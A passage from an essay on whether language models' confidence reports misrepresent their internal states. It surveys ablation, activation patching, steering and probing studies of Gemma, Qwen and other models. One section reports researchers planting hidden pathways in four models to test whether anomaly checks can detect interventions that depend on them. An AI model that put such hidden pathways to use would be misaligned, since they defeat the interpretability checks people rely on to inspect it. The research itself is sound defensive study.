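|---|---|
| The report is about the state and is now false | Correct the signal behind the report and see whether the model does better in the predicted way |
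| The report was never about the state | Strengthen and weaken the state by degrees, within its normal range, and see whether the report ever follows |
| A copy of the state survives | Look for components that matter only after the ablation, and ablate them too |
| The model computed the confidence before the ablation took effect | Ablate the state at an earlier point |
| The model always gives the same report | Ask questions that range from trivial to unanswerable |
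| The ablation damaged whatever reads the signal | Read the signal with a probe, then set it to known values and see whether the report follows |
| The activations are unlike any the model met in training | Try other replacement values, and keep later activity within its normal range |

Surviving copies are a well-documented problem. In a standard test, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has to continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, help produce "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the right name normally scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and that ablating all three heads reduces this gap by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

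Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component if researchers examine each component only in the intact model. Their method therefore compares the effect of ablating a component before and after removing the main ones:

score(u) = effect of ablating u after removing S − effect of ablating u in the intact model

where S is the set of main components and u is a candidate backup. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this identified the known backups with a score of 0.94, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the method wasn't just responding to damage in general. In the confidence case, a similar search could look for components that begin to matter to the report once the retrieval has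 gone. It should look at the report as well as the answer, because a copy might still affect one when it no longer affects the other.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that backups switch on at all. They asked four models to judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Each statement had a partner that differed only in being false where the first was true, or the reverse. The researchers then set the neurons to graded doses, λ:

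activation = midpoint of the pair − (λ/2) × (partner's activation − original activation)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron alone, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value. Within this range, the contribution of a later component r to the verdict was close to a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope, γ, that differed reliably from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they had already been opposing the main neurons, and weakening those neurons reduced this opposition. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at doses in between fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's name task, so it plausibly explains much of the compensation there too.

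A report could persist after an ablation whether it is false or unrelated to the state. An ablation also may not remove the state, because replacing an activation with zero or an average gives it another value, which may still mean something to the rest of the network. If an average replacement amounts to middling retrieval, then a report of middling confidence is true, so it is worth measuring the feature again after the ablation. Testing several doses is also more informative than a single deletion, since a report that stays flat while retrieval goes from strong to weak is much better evidence of no relation than a report that survives one drastic change.

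Harding discusses a method that repeatedly removes whatever a linear probe can use to read a property. Even when a linear probe finds nothing afterwards, a more complex probe can still recover the property, and perhaps the network can too.

Timing is a problem especially for confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found that the activations behind a model's confidence rating form just after its answer, before the prompt asks for a rating. An ablation after that point may come too late to affect the rating. Even then, the rating might not be false. If "95 per cent" describes the retrieval that produced the answer, and that retrieval was strong at the time, the rating is true of a state that no longer exists.

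A model that answers "95" to every question will also do so after an ablation. Its report might still be about the state, but the ablation provides no evidence of this. Researchers can sometimes learn more from the scores the model assigns to possible answers, because the score for "95" may fall without changing the answer.

Damage to the mechanism that reads the signal causes what Baker and colleagues call misuse. If retrieval is lost and the internal signal has dropped accordingly, the signal is correct and the error arises between the signal and the report. A probe can reveal this, but it may also read the signal better than the network does. Baker and colleagues point out that two groups of activity patterns can be distinct in principle and still be impossible for a limited reader to separate. That is a good reason to also set the signal to known values and observe how the model itself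 responds.

### When the replacement is itself misleading

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing an activation. Deletion removes information that the network needed. "Spoofing" inserts information that makes the network treat the input as a different one, or that conflicts with its other activations in ways that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that harms the model's predictions least. For the median component in GPT-2 small's name task, this method did 11 per cent of the damage done by replacing the activation with zero, and 33 per cent of the damage done by replacing it with an average. Much of the damage that seems to come from losing a component may therefore come from the misleading replacement.

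Their method chooses the replacement that best preserves the model's output. If that output included the confidence report, the search would favour replacements that left the report unchanged, which would bias the experiment towards finding no change. Researchers could instead choose the replacement using only other outputs, then check the report.

Unfamiliar activations can also open hidden pathways. The risk is greater with strong interventions, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* notes that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* found that measuring how far an altered activation is from normal ones is a poor way to detect the problem. The researchers planted hidden pathways in four language models, all inactive on every test sentence. Switching the pathways off showed which successful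 interventions had depended on them. In a task about pronouns, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying those interventions, where 0.5 is chance.

Examining activity later in the network worked better. The researchers forced later neurons back into the range they occupy in ordinary runs with the same output, and measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. This check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual. To adapt the check, we could ablate the retrieval, force later neurons into the range that normally accompanies a report of 95 per cent, and see whether the model still gives that report. If it doesn't, the report probably depended on unusual activity.

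How often this happens seems to depend on the model and the method. In ordinary versions of GPT-2 and the Pythia language models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did on a verb-agreement task, but only when the search method excluded the most likely location of the genuine mechanism.

### How much evidence is an unchanged report?

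A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why an unchanged report alone is weak evidence of misrepresentation. Suppose that before the experiment we think the report is equally likely to be about the retrieval or not. If it is, we give a 70 per cent chance that it will change after the ablation, a 10 per cent chance that it will stay the same and be false, and a 20 per cent chance that it will stay the same for a technical reason, such as a surviving copy. If it isn't, we give a 95 per cent chance that it will stay the same.

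| Outcome | Probability before the experiment | Probability once the report stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| About the retrieval, unchanged and false | 5% | 8% |
| About the retrieval, unchanged for a technical reason | 10% | 16% |
| Not about the retrieval, unchanged | 47.5% | 76% |
| Changed | 37.5% | 0% |

The probability of an unchanged report is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.475 = 0.625, so by Bayes' theorem

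P(misrepresentation | unchanged) = 0.05 / 0.625 = 0.08

The unchanged report has raised the probability of misrepresentation from 5 to 8 per cent, and the probability that the report was never about the retrieval from 50 to 76 per cent. An unchanged report is almost equally likely under either explanation, so the result favours misrepresentation over no relation by a factor of only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Different starting assumptions would change the percentages, but this factor would stay close to 1 as long as unrelated reports rarely change.

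The correction test can raise the probability of misrepresentation much more. Suppose it succeeds 80 per cent of the time in cases of misrepresentation and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. If it succeeds here, the probability of misrepresentation rises from 8 to about 41 per cent. Suppose we also find that the report follows retrieval strength in intact runs, even when retrieval strength doesn't match correctness. Suppose we would expect this finding 90 per cent of the time if the report is about retrieval and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't. If the two checks are independent, the probability rises to about 66 per cent.

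### Does the test assume what the signal is about?

We can call the report of 95 per cent an error only if we already have some view of what would make it true. Harding's test doesn't avoid this, because a probe learns whatever property its labels describe. The same signal will count as a reading of retrieval strength if researchers train the probe on retrieval strength, or of correctness if they train it on correctness. Researchers can use the test to compare proposals about what a signal means, but they have to supply the proposals themselves.

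Researchers can avoid circularity by establishing a signal's content from evidence other than its supposed errors. Someone who finds an unlabelled gauge in an old car can fill and drain the tank, warm and cool the engine, and discover that the needle follows only the fuel. They can also watch the driver refuel when the needle is low. If it later reads half on an empty tank, they have good grounds, independent of that reading, for calling it wrong. With a language model, researchers could first establish how a signal behaves and how the model uses it in intact runs, then write down what it should mean, and only then ablate anything.

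How a system uses a signal helps to show when the signal is wrong, as well as what it represents. Baker and colleagues give the example of a hand grasping at empty air, which suggests that an internal state had the effect that would have been appropriate if an object had been there. In the note-taking example, a high signal on a weak retrieval makes the model skip a note as if the retrieval had been strong. This explains why the model loses points without assuming that every mismatch is an error.

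Normal cases and use may still leave more than one candidate for what a signal is about, as they do for the cells that make a frog snap at prey. A model's signal could also have two uses, affecting both whether the model saves notes and how it phrases an answer. Researchers can then say only that the signal is false under one of its uses, and they should name that use.

### Is the network running another algorithm correctly?

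*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) considers a more radical way to explain errors away. In one of its examples, a child sees two shapes and two faces and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. A simple algorithm would check whether the shapes match, check whether the faces match, and compare the results. A neural network trained on the task might contain a state for each of these steps.

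Suppose the network follows this algorithm, except that one pair of different faces puts it into the state it normally enters for matching faces, and it gives the wrong answer. The natural description is that the state misrepresents the faces. The network also perfectly follows a second algorithm, identical to the first except that it treats this pair as matching, and on that description it has made no internal error. In the same way, all 100 mismatches in the note-taking example could be described as correct steps of a more unusual algorithm.

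This is the disjunction problem again, with algorithms in place of causes. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the first algorithm may still explain more, either because it is simpler or because the larger system treats the odd response as an error and tends to correct it. They also emphasise generalisation. If a child really compares the two relations, we can predict how the child will do with arrows instead of faces, which we couldn't do from a special exception for one pair of faces.

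We can put a rough number on simplicity. One description of the note-taking model's signal is "high when retrieval is strong", with 100 errors. The alternative that removes the errors has to list which 100 of the 1,000 questions are exceptions, which takes about

log₂(number of ways to choose 100 questions from 1,000) ≈ 464 bits

and it predicts nothing about new questions. The exceptions might turn out to have a pattern, however. If the signal is high for all the familiar questions and low for all the unfamiliar ones, then "high when the question is familiar" needs no list and makes predictions about new questions. In that case the apparent errors about retrieval were correct readings of familiarity, and the rival description deserves to win.

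Requiring an algorithm to match what happens inside the network rules out algorithms that reach the same answers by a different route, but not the algorithm with the exception, which matches the network's internal steps at least as well as the simpler one does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set this requirement in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they distinguish explanations that reproduce a model's outputs from explanations that also match its intermediate steps.

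A close match can also be too easy to find. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and colleagues, which rests on fairly weak assumptions. If translations of a network's activations can be arbitrarily complicated, then for any algorithm, some translation will make the network an implementation of it. Researchers therefore need to restrict which translations they allow, for example to linear ones. Geiger and colleagues think the right restriction may depend on the system and on what we want to explain.

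That leaves room for Egan's worry that our preference for simple explanations shouldn't determine what a state means, though the suggestion about correction is less vulnerable to it. Suppose that when the signal is high but the retrieval comes back empty, the model sometimes lowers the signal and saves a note. If its algorithm were the one with the exceptions, the high signal would have been correct, and the model would lose fewer points by replacing correct readings with incorrect ones.

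## Does a model's confidence follow the state of its answer?

If a language model's stated confidence is about its answer, damaging the answer should change that confidence. Kumaran and colleagues tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B. Gemma answered trivia questions, then was given each question again with its earlier answer filled in. It had to pick one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without explaining its choice.

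Gemma got 77.4 per cent of the questions right. A standard way to measure how well ratings separate right answers from wrong ones is to imagine drawing one of each at random:

discrimination = P(the right answer has the higher rating) + ½ P(the ratings are equal)

Perfect ratings score 1, and ratings that have nothing to do with correctness score 0.5. Gemma's scored 0.71.

The researchers then took 200 answers that Gemma had rated highly and replaced the input activations for each answer's tokens with averages from other trials. This removed the answer's content from the input but left the question intact. Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest rating, and the rating changed in every trial.

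The new rating of "No chance" may well be right, because the damaged prompt no longer contains a recognisable answer. But garbled text could lower a rating for reasons unrelated to how well the model remembers a fact, so the collapse doesn't show that confidence changes by degrees as retrieval gets better or worse.

### When does the rating form?

A model could work out its confidence only when asked, by looking back at the question and answer, or it could evaluate the answer right after reading it and store the result. To find out which, Kumaran and colleagues left the answers garbled and restored the original activation at one position at a time.

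Doing this at the line break just after the answer restored part of the original confidence, and worked best around layer 25 of 62. Doing it at the last token before the rating restored nearly all of it, but only from about layer 30. Doing it at the token after the line break had no effect. Tokens in these models can't attend to later tokens, so the activation at the line break can't depend on the request for a rating, which comes later. Gemma had apparently evaluated the answer before it reached the request.

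Blocking attention between positions led to the same conclusion. With a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9, blocking attention from the final position to the line break changed about 21 per cent of the ratings, while blocking it to the question and the answer changed about 10 per cent, no more than a control did. The information seems to travel from the answer to the line break, and from there to the rating.

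Replacing the activation at the line break with an average only partly disrupted the ratings. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, this ablation had no detectable effect, although restoring and swapping activations there both did. Probes showed that information about the eventual rating had built up across the written reasoning, so copies of that information at other positions probably made up for the loss.

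Kumaran and colleagues argue that such an average does not represent medium confidence, just as averaging the word vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" does not produce "mediocre". They may have ruled this out too soon. In another experiment, they raised and lowered the ratings by adding or subtracting the difference between a high-confidence average and a low-confidence one. If confidence varies along the line between those two averages, the average of the two groups lies halfway along it and could represent medium confidence.

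The position just before the answer matters most for judging whether the ratings are about an internal state, because the activation there selects the answer's first token. Steering, patching and ablation at that position had no detectable effect on the ratings. Six summaries of the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38 per cent, so the ratings did not simply repeat those probabilities.

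Gemma's rating appears to follow an evaluation of the finished answer much more than the state that selected it. The set-up makes this more likely, because Gemma was rating an answer from an earlier run, and the retrieval behind that answer was over (although reading the question again probably set off a similar one). If a researcher ablated the state that selects "Canberra" but left the word in the prompt, and the rating didn't change, the rating might still be correct as an evaluation of the word "Canberra".

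### Giving one answer another answer's confidence

Lowering a high rating by inserting an activation from a low-confidence trial comes closest to producing a false report on demand. Kumaran and colleagues did this at the line break in 400 trials, and also did the reverse, which raised low ratings. To control for the general disturbance of inserting a foreign activation, they swapped activations between trials with similar ratings, and they matched the trials for length. The effect was strongest at layer 26. On a multiple-choice test and in Magistral, the swaps mostly raised ratings, perhaps because nearly all ratings there were high to begin with.

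Suppose Gemma has strongly retrieved "Canberra", and the researchers insert an activation from a trial in which it had difficulty naming a hare's nest. Its confidence rating for "Canberra" drops. Whether the inserted activation is a false reading depends on what a low reading means.

| If a low reading means | In the Canberra trial it is |
|---|---|
| "This answer is probably wrong" | False |
| "I retrieved this answer weakly" | False |
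| "This question is unfamiliar" | False |
| "Choose a low rating" | Neither true nor false |

The table assumes that the activation is about the trial it has been moved to, and this also needs an argument. If a teacher sticks a note reading "check this answer" on one exam paper and someone moves it to another, readers will take it to be about the paper it is now on. If the note gave the original pupil's name, it would still be about that pupil. The activation seems more like the note without a name, because later layers use it to rate whichever answer is in their own prompt. On a theory like Millikan's, where what a state is about depends on the part of the system that uses it, the reading would therefore be false of "Canberra". On a theory where it depends on the state's actual cause, the reading could still be about the hare's nest, and still be true.

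The swap can't distinguish between the rows of the table, because the researchers selected trials by their ratings. Trials with low ratings probably involve harder and less familiar questions as well as more wrong answers. The steering experiment narrows the options slightly, because the 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence trials used to build the steering vector all had right answers. The vector therefore can't simply mark the difference between right and wrong. It could still mean "this is probably right", since a right answer can look doubtful. A more decisive swap would use activations from trials in which the model strongly retrieved "Sydney", and from others in which it guessed "Canberra" by luck.

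The activation forms before any mention of a rating in the prompt. This timing is evidence against the last row, at least if the instruction is specifically about ratings, but it doesn't rule out a more general control signal, like the traffic light to which Proust compares feelings of knowing.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

A signal that affects what a model does, as well as what it reports, would be a better candidate for having content. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, looked for such a signal in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options, and later answered them again with abstaining as a fifth option.

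The researchers measured confidence in two ways during the first round. One was a rating on the same ten-class scale, which the model gave in a separate pass after seeing its own answer. The other was calibrated confidence, which comes from the scores z that the model assigns to the options. The researchers divide these by a constant τ before converting them into probabilities:

calibrated confidence = softmax(z / τ)

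They choose τ so that, on a separate set of questions, answers with 70 per cent confidence are right about 70 per cent of the time. For GPT-4o, τ was 4.1. If there were only two options and their scores differed by 4.1, the raw probabilities would be 98 and 2 per cent, and the calibrated ones 73 and 27.

Calibrated confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its calibrated confidence was about 77 per cent. The ratings also helped predict abstention in all four models after controlling for calibrated confidence, even though they were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The ratings and calibrated confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4.

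In Gemma, a probe at the last position before the answer predicted 39 per cent of the variation in the ratings and 58 per cent of the variation in calibrated confidence. Most of what it predicted about each measure could not be predicted from the other. The activations added 27 percentage points to what calibrated confidence predicted about the ratings, and 45 points to what the ratings predicted about calibrated confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues conclude that both measures are partial readings of a richer internal state. These results are compatible with the trivia experiments, where interventions before the answer did not change the ratings, because a probe can find information that the rating doesn't use. Also, in the multiple-choice task, the model had already read all the possible answers by the position that was probed.

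If models have several partly independent confidence signals, a rating that disagrees with the token probabilities may be accurate about something else.

The researchers also steered Gemma's activations, and its abstention rate ranged from 66.5 per cent with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0 per cent with the strongest push towards high confidence. However, they derived the steering vector by comparing trials according to how far the best answer's probability exceeded that of abstaining. Adding it might change the model's confidence and thereby its choice, or it might directly make the model more or less likely to abstain. In a statistical analysis, a shift of probability between abstaining and answering accounted for 67 per cent of the effect, but that shift is very close to the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

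Carruthers's explanation of the skipping monkeys could account for even a clear effect on abstention. The models were prompted to abstain if they saw no clearly correct answer, and a model could do so by assessing the options without representing its own uncertainty.

### Reports that hardly change

Smaller models often give nearly the same confidence for every answer. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model answered 57.2 per cent correctly but stated near-maximum confidence 97.7 per cent of the time. Its stated confidence had a discrimination score of 0.554, close to chance. A measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over possible first tokens scored 0.701, and probes on its activations scored up to 0.837.

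Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found a similar gap in Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that takes images as well as text. The model had to identify the food in 100 photographs, which Ferdous also darkened, blurred or otherwise degraded to make 19 conditions in all. Its average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Ferdous compared this with internal confidence, the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

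On the original photographs Qwen made only one mistake, too few for a useful comparison. Under strong glare it made 13, and internal confidence separated them from the right answers with a score of 0.91, against 0.69 for stated confidence. On photographs that Ferdous had shrunk and enlarged again, the scores were 0.95 and 0.50. But in the darkest photographs accuracy fell to 22 per cent, slightly below what guessing would achieve, while internal confidence hardly fell and stated confidence still averaged 0.87. The score for internal confidence was 0.62, which was not clearly better than chance. Ferdous warns that the prompt, which included worked examples, may have led the model to repeat a stock figure.

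How confident a model appears also depends on how it is asked to express its uncertainty. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box but not the white one, and the question is whether it is in the blue one. On puzzles like this, which have no definite answer, the model answered as if certain 14 per cent of the time when it could choose its own words, and 27 per cent when the prompt invited it to reply "I don't know". When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it chose 5 80 per cent of the time.

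They then found 20 internal features that were more active when the model expressed uncertainty in words. Strengthening them corrected 32 of 34 overconfident sentences and turned 30 of 82 definite answers into "I don't know". At three times their usual strength, the same features corrected only 1 of 241 overconfident numbers. The numbers are harder to interpret, though, because the model gave them without first giving an answer. A 5 could mean that the model was certain the pencil is in the blue box, or that it was justifiably certain nobody can tell.

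### Does a near-constant report misrepresent anything?

A car might have a dashboard sticker that reads "Tank full". The sticker is false whenever the tank isn't full, because English words have accuracy conditions wherever they appear. But nothing in the car's fuel system is misrepresenting the fuel level, so the owner would find no faulty sensor to repair.

A near-constant "95 per cent" could be a sticker of this kind. One wrong answer doesn't make a 95 per cent estimate false, but Gemma 3 4B's estimates can't all be good if it gives 95 per cent to almost every answer and is right 57 per cent of the time. Read as ordinary English, its reports are badly misleading, but this doesn't show that a state inside the model misrepresents its answers. By Harding's first criterion, a state that carries no information about a property doesn't represent it, so a signal that never varied with the answers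 wouldn't misrepresent them.

Qwen2-VL's figure of "about 90 per cent" can be read more charitably, as an estimate of how often it answers such questions correctly. A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is similarly right about the climate if it rains on 30 per cent of days. On this reading, Qwen's report was roughly true until the photographs became very dark, since the model was right between 87 and 100 per cent of the time in most conditions.

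A real signal may also lie behind the constant figure. The results of Mazzaccara and colleagues offer some support for this. When they strengthened the uncertainty features, the average score drifted steadily downwards, but the model had been giving "5" a probability of about 0.95 on these errors, so the drift almost never changed its choice. There may therefore be a weak connection between uncertainty and the number, which researchers would miss if they recorded only the number.

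Training can create a much stronger connection. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and trained Gemma 3 4B to give a confidence based on how many were right, from 5 per cent for none to 95 per cent for all ten. The planned version failed because it included only questions whose most common answer was correct, and so had almost no examples of low confidence. With all the questions included, the model learned to give a confidence of either 5 or 95 per cent on new questions. Its answers were right 22.3 per cent of the time when it gave 5 and 77.1 per cent when it gave 95, and the discrimination score rose to 0.774. Training on the same confidence figures in shuffled order left the score at 0.501. The successful version was exploratory, and the model's accuracy fell from 57.2 to 49.7 per cent.

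This doesn't show that the original report was about the answers. If someone connects the sticker to a float in the tank, it becomes a gauge, but it wasn't one before. Cacioli describes the new report's training signal as self-consistency, but the target depended on how many of the ten answers were *correct*. A model that answered "Sydney" ten times out of ten would be perfectly consistent, but its target would be 5 per cent. If a report's content comes from its training, the new report should therefore be about whether the answer is right, and a reading of 95 for a confident "Sydney" would be false.

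### Familiar names with missing facts

There are real cases like that of the person whose name is famous but about whom a model has stored no facts. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. In Gemma 2 they found features that were active almost exclusively on names the model could recall facts about, and others for names it couldn't. The same features worked for basketball players, films, cities and songs. "Michael Jordan" activated the "known" feature, and "Michael Joordan" the "unknown" one.

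Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and could also make it refuse to answer about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly. The model normally declined to answer about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when the "known" feature was strengthened. These interventions were strong, with added vectors about twice as large as the residual stream, though random features of the same strength served as a comparison.

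In 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model declines to answer by default, and "known entity" features inhibit the refusal. A familiar name, such as AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's, may switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the fact that the user wants, and nothing then prevents it from giving an answer that merely sounds plausible.

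*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a search for an internal signal that marks invented answers in a small model. It identifies a feature that promotes the opening word of a refusal, but the search through 32,768 features found nothing comparable for wrong answers. The features most associated with wrong answers concerned topic and phrasing. A different set of features might reveal such a signal, but the result fits the idea that a model invents an answer by default when it does not refuse.

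It is hard to tell whether the "known" feature misrepresents what the model has stored, because of how Ferrando and colleagues selected names. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. That is sensible for finding a feature, but the discarded names probably included many that were familiar to the model but had few facts attached. Those are the names that could distinguish "I know facts about this" from "this is familiar".

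Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, provides some of the missing evidence, from four Polish language models of different sizes. Even in the smallest model, measures of how concentrated the activations were separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. The models were much worse at recalling facts. From smallest to largest, they described 0, 2, 10 and 19 of 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, or 6, 16, 24 and 33 under more lenient marking. In a typical mistake, a model correctly identified the footballer Robert Lewandowski but added a world championship he never won. None of the measures separated right answers about the famous athletes from wrong ones as reliably as famous names could be separated from invented ones. Across 2,520 responses, the models declined to answer only twice.

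So in these models familiarity often doesn't match knowledge of the facts, and the easily measured signal tracks familiarity. Brzezinka didn't test the features that Ferrando and colleagues found, but the result makes it more likely that signals like these mean "this is familiar". If they do, the signal is correct about Lewandowski. A sense of familiarity can also be wrong, though. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise between 14 and 20 per cent of invented names.

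The features' effects are the best argument for the other reading. Ferrando and colleagues found that the "unknown" feature suppresses the attention heads that normally fetch facts about a name. They also found the features in Gemma before it was trained as a chatbot, so later training seems to have adapted an existing mechanism to control refusals as well. On a theory like Millikan's or Shea's, these functions support the reading "I have facts about this", which is false when the model has no facts about the name.

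A stored falsehood is a different case. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post on the same features, Gemma placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when the prompt was in Arabic, and steering still affected this wrong answer. The feature could be loosely true here if it means that the model has a fact about the entity, since there is an answer to retrieve, but it would be false if it means that the answer is right.

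### Removing the monitor

All these experiments leave any monitoring mechanism in place. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) removed one from a small artificial agent. In a grid world, the agent sees one of two faint cues and has to report which it saw. A shared memory called the workspace holds the cue. A separate network, the self-model, takes the agent's intended action and a summary of the workspace as input, and it alone produces the agent's confidence. Phua trained the confidence output to predict whether the agent's own decision would be right.

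When Phua replaced the self-model's output with zeros, the agent's accuracy barely changed, from 88.5 to 88.2 per cent. Its confidence became almost constant at about 0.54, and the discrimination score fell from 0.92 to exactly 0.50. Phua compares this to blindsight, in which people with brain damage respond correctly to things they deny seeing. Feeding noise, or the self-model's values in scrambled order, to the confidence output had much the same effect as zeros, so the agent needed the information in the self-model, not just some activity there.

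Phua also did the opposite, disabling the workspace and leaving the self-model intact. Confidence again became uninformative, with a score of 0.49. This shows that useful confidence depended on the workspace, but the result would have been the same if the decision and the confidence had both come directly from the workspace, with no monitor. Removing the self-model rules out that explanation, because it showed that confidence relied on a component the decision didn't need.

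This result is not very surprising in this agent, because Phua designed the decision to bypass the self-model. It would be a discovery in a language model, since nobody designed the connections there. Ablating the activation after Gemma's answer is the nearest equivalent so far, but the answer has already been written by then, so the ablation couldn't have harmed it. A closer parallel would be to find a component that a model uses to monitor its retrieval *while* it answers, remove it, and see whether the answers stay as good while the confidence stops distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

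Removing a monitor still wouldn't show what it was about. For Phua's agent, we can tell from the training that the confidence output was for predicting whether a decision was right. The constant 0.54 is therefore more like the reading of a gauge with a cut wire than a number on a sticker, and it is too low for an agent that is right 88 per cent of the time. It also loses the agent points. A confidence above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins a point if the decision is right and loses one if it is wrong, while a lower confidence scores nothing. An agent that always bets would average 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 points. Lowering its confidence below 0.5 on only the wrong decisions would raise that to 0.88, which is the kind of improvement the correction test looks for.

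## Do self-reports register damage, tampering or a missing choice?

Anton's syndrome is roughly the reverse of blindsight. After damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain, a patient is blind but insists that they can see, and may describe a doctor's tie or blame poor light for walking into a chair. It is a form of anosognosia, in which a person doesn't recognise that brain damage has impaired an ability. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) cites evidence that unawareness of lost movement, lost sight and lost touch can each occur separately, which suggests that the brain has no single monitor for all its abilities.

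When the patient says "I can see your tie", they are saying something false about their own vision. For decades before the injury, their reports of seeing depended on whether they could see. They said they couldn't when the lights went out, and other people relied on these reports. They still apply the concept of seeing correctly to other people. The damage broke a connection that used to work, as happens when a fuel gauge jams. A patient who correctly guesses that the tie is red is still wrong about seeing it.

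It is harder to say whether the patient misdescribes a real state or describes one that doesn't exist. Some patients may have vivid visual imagery and mistake it for sight. Others may have no visual state at all, which would be the targetless case that higher-order theorists debate. The patient's claim to see is false either way. A language model that fails to report damage usually has no comparable history of making such reports accurately.

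### Models with compressed weights

Izawa and colleagues impaired four models using several methods of quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16. The researchers asked each version of the models whether anyone had modified it internally, whether its weights were quantized, and whether those weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. They asked each question in 240 variants, and the models had to answer without reasoning first.

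The 8-bit models answered much like the uncompressed ones. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed, and the answers varied widely with the quantization method. Izawa and colleagues think the shifts they found came from general deterioration and not from awareness of it. They also showed the models a sample of their own writing before asking, because some patients who deny being paralysed have recognised their paralysis after watching themselves on video. This didn't consistently help the models.

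"Damage" is too strong a word for some of these changes. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 8-bit compression changed the average scores of three of the four models by 0.2 points or less, so there was little impairment to report. But the simplest 4-bit method cut Qwen3-32B's score from 69.1 to 25.8.

To look for traces of compression inside the models, the researchers then gave the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions identical prompts and trained a probe to identify each version from its activations at the last token. The probe did no better than the chance accuracy of one third before the first compressed layer, reached nearly 100 per cent immediately after it, and stayed above 80 per cent to the end. Using only the length of the activation vectors gave at most about 60 per cent accuracy, while using only their direction worked as well as using the full vectors. A simple size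 threshold, like the tampering detector that Singh and colleagues imagine, would therefore miss much of the difference.

Compression left almost no trace in the models' writing. When the uncompressed model read text from all three versions, a probe on its activations identified the source less than 40 per cent of the time. Training the uncompressed model to judge a single text produced similar results, although it could often pick out the 4-bit text when it had others for comparison. The lack of a clear trace may be why seeing a sample of their own writing didn't help the models.

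When an 8-bit model answers "16-bit", the sentence is false. But the answers carried little or no information about precision in any version of the model, including the intact one, so there is no reason to think that a signal inside the model misrepresents its precision. The patient has an internal signal that no longer tracks the patient's state, whereas the model seems never to have had such a signal for its precision. The probe's success doesn't change this, because the model may not use the information that a probe can read.

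Izawa and colleagues then tried to build the missing connection by training one small set of additional weights to work with all three versions. They used the same prompts for each version, so the right answer could be inferred only from the activations. Accuracy passed 90 per cent within 600 training steps and eventually reached 100 per cent. As a control, they repeated the training with three identical 16-bit copies and arbitrary labels, and accuracy stayed at chance.

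The trained readout failed on compression methods not used in its training. When the researchers compressed models to 8 bits with a new method, the models always answered "16-bit". Accuracy also fell sharply when they kept the original method and changed only how many weights it processes as a group.

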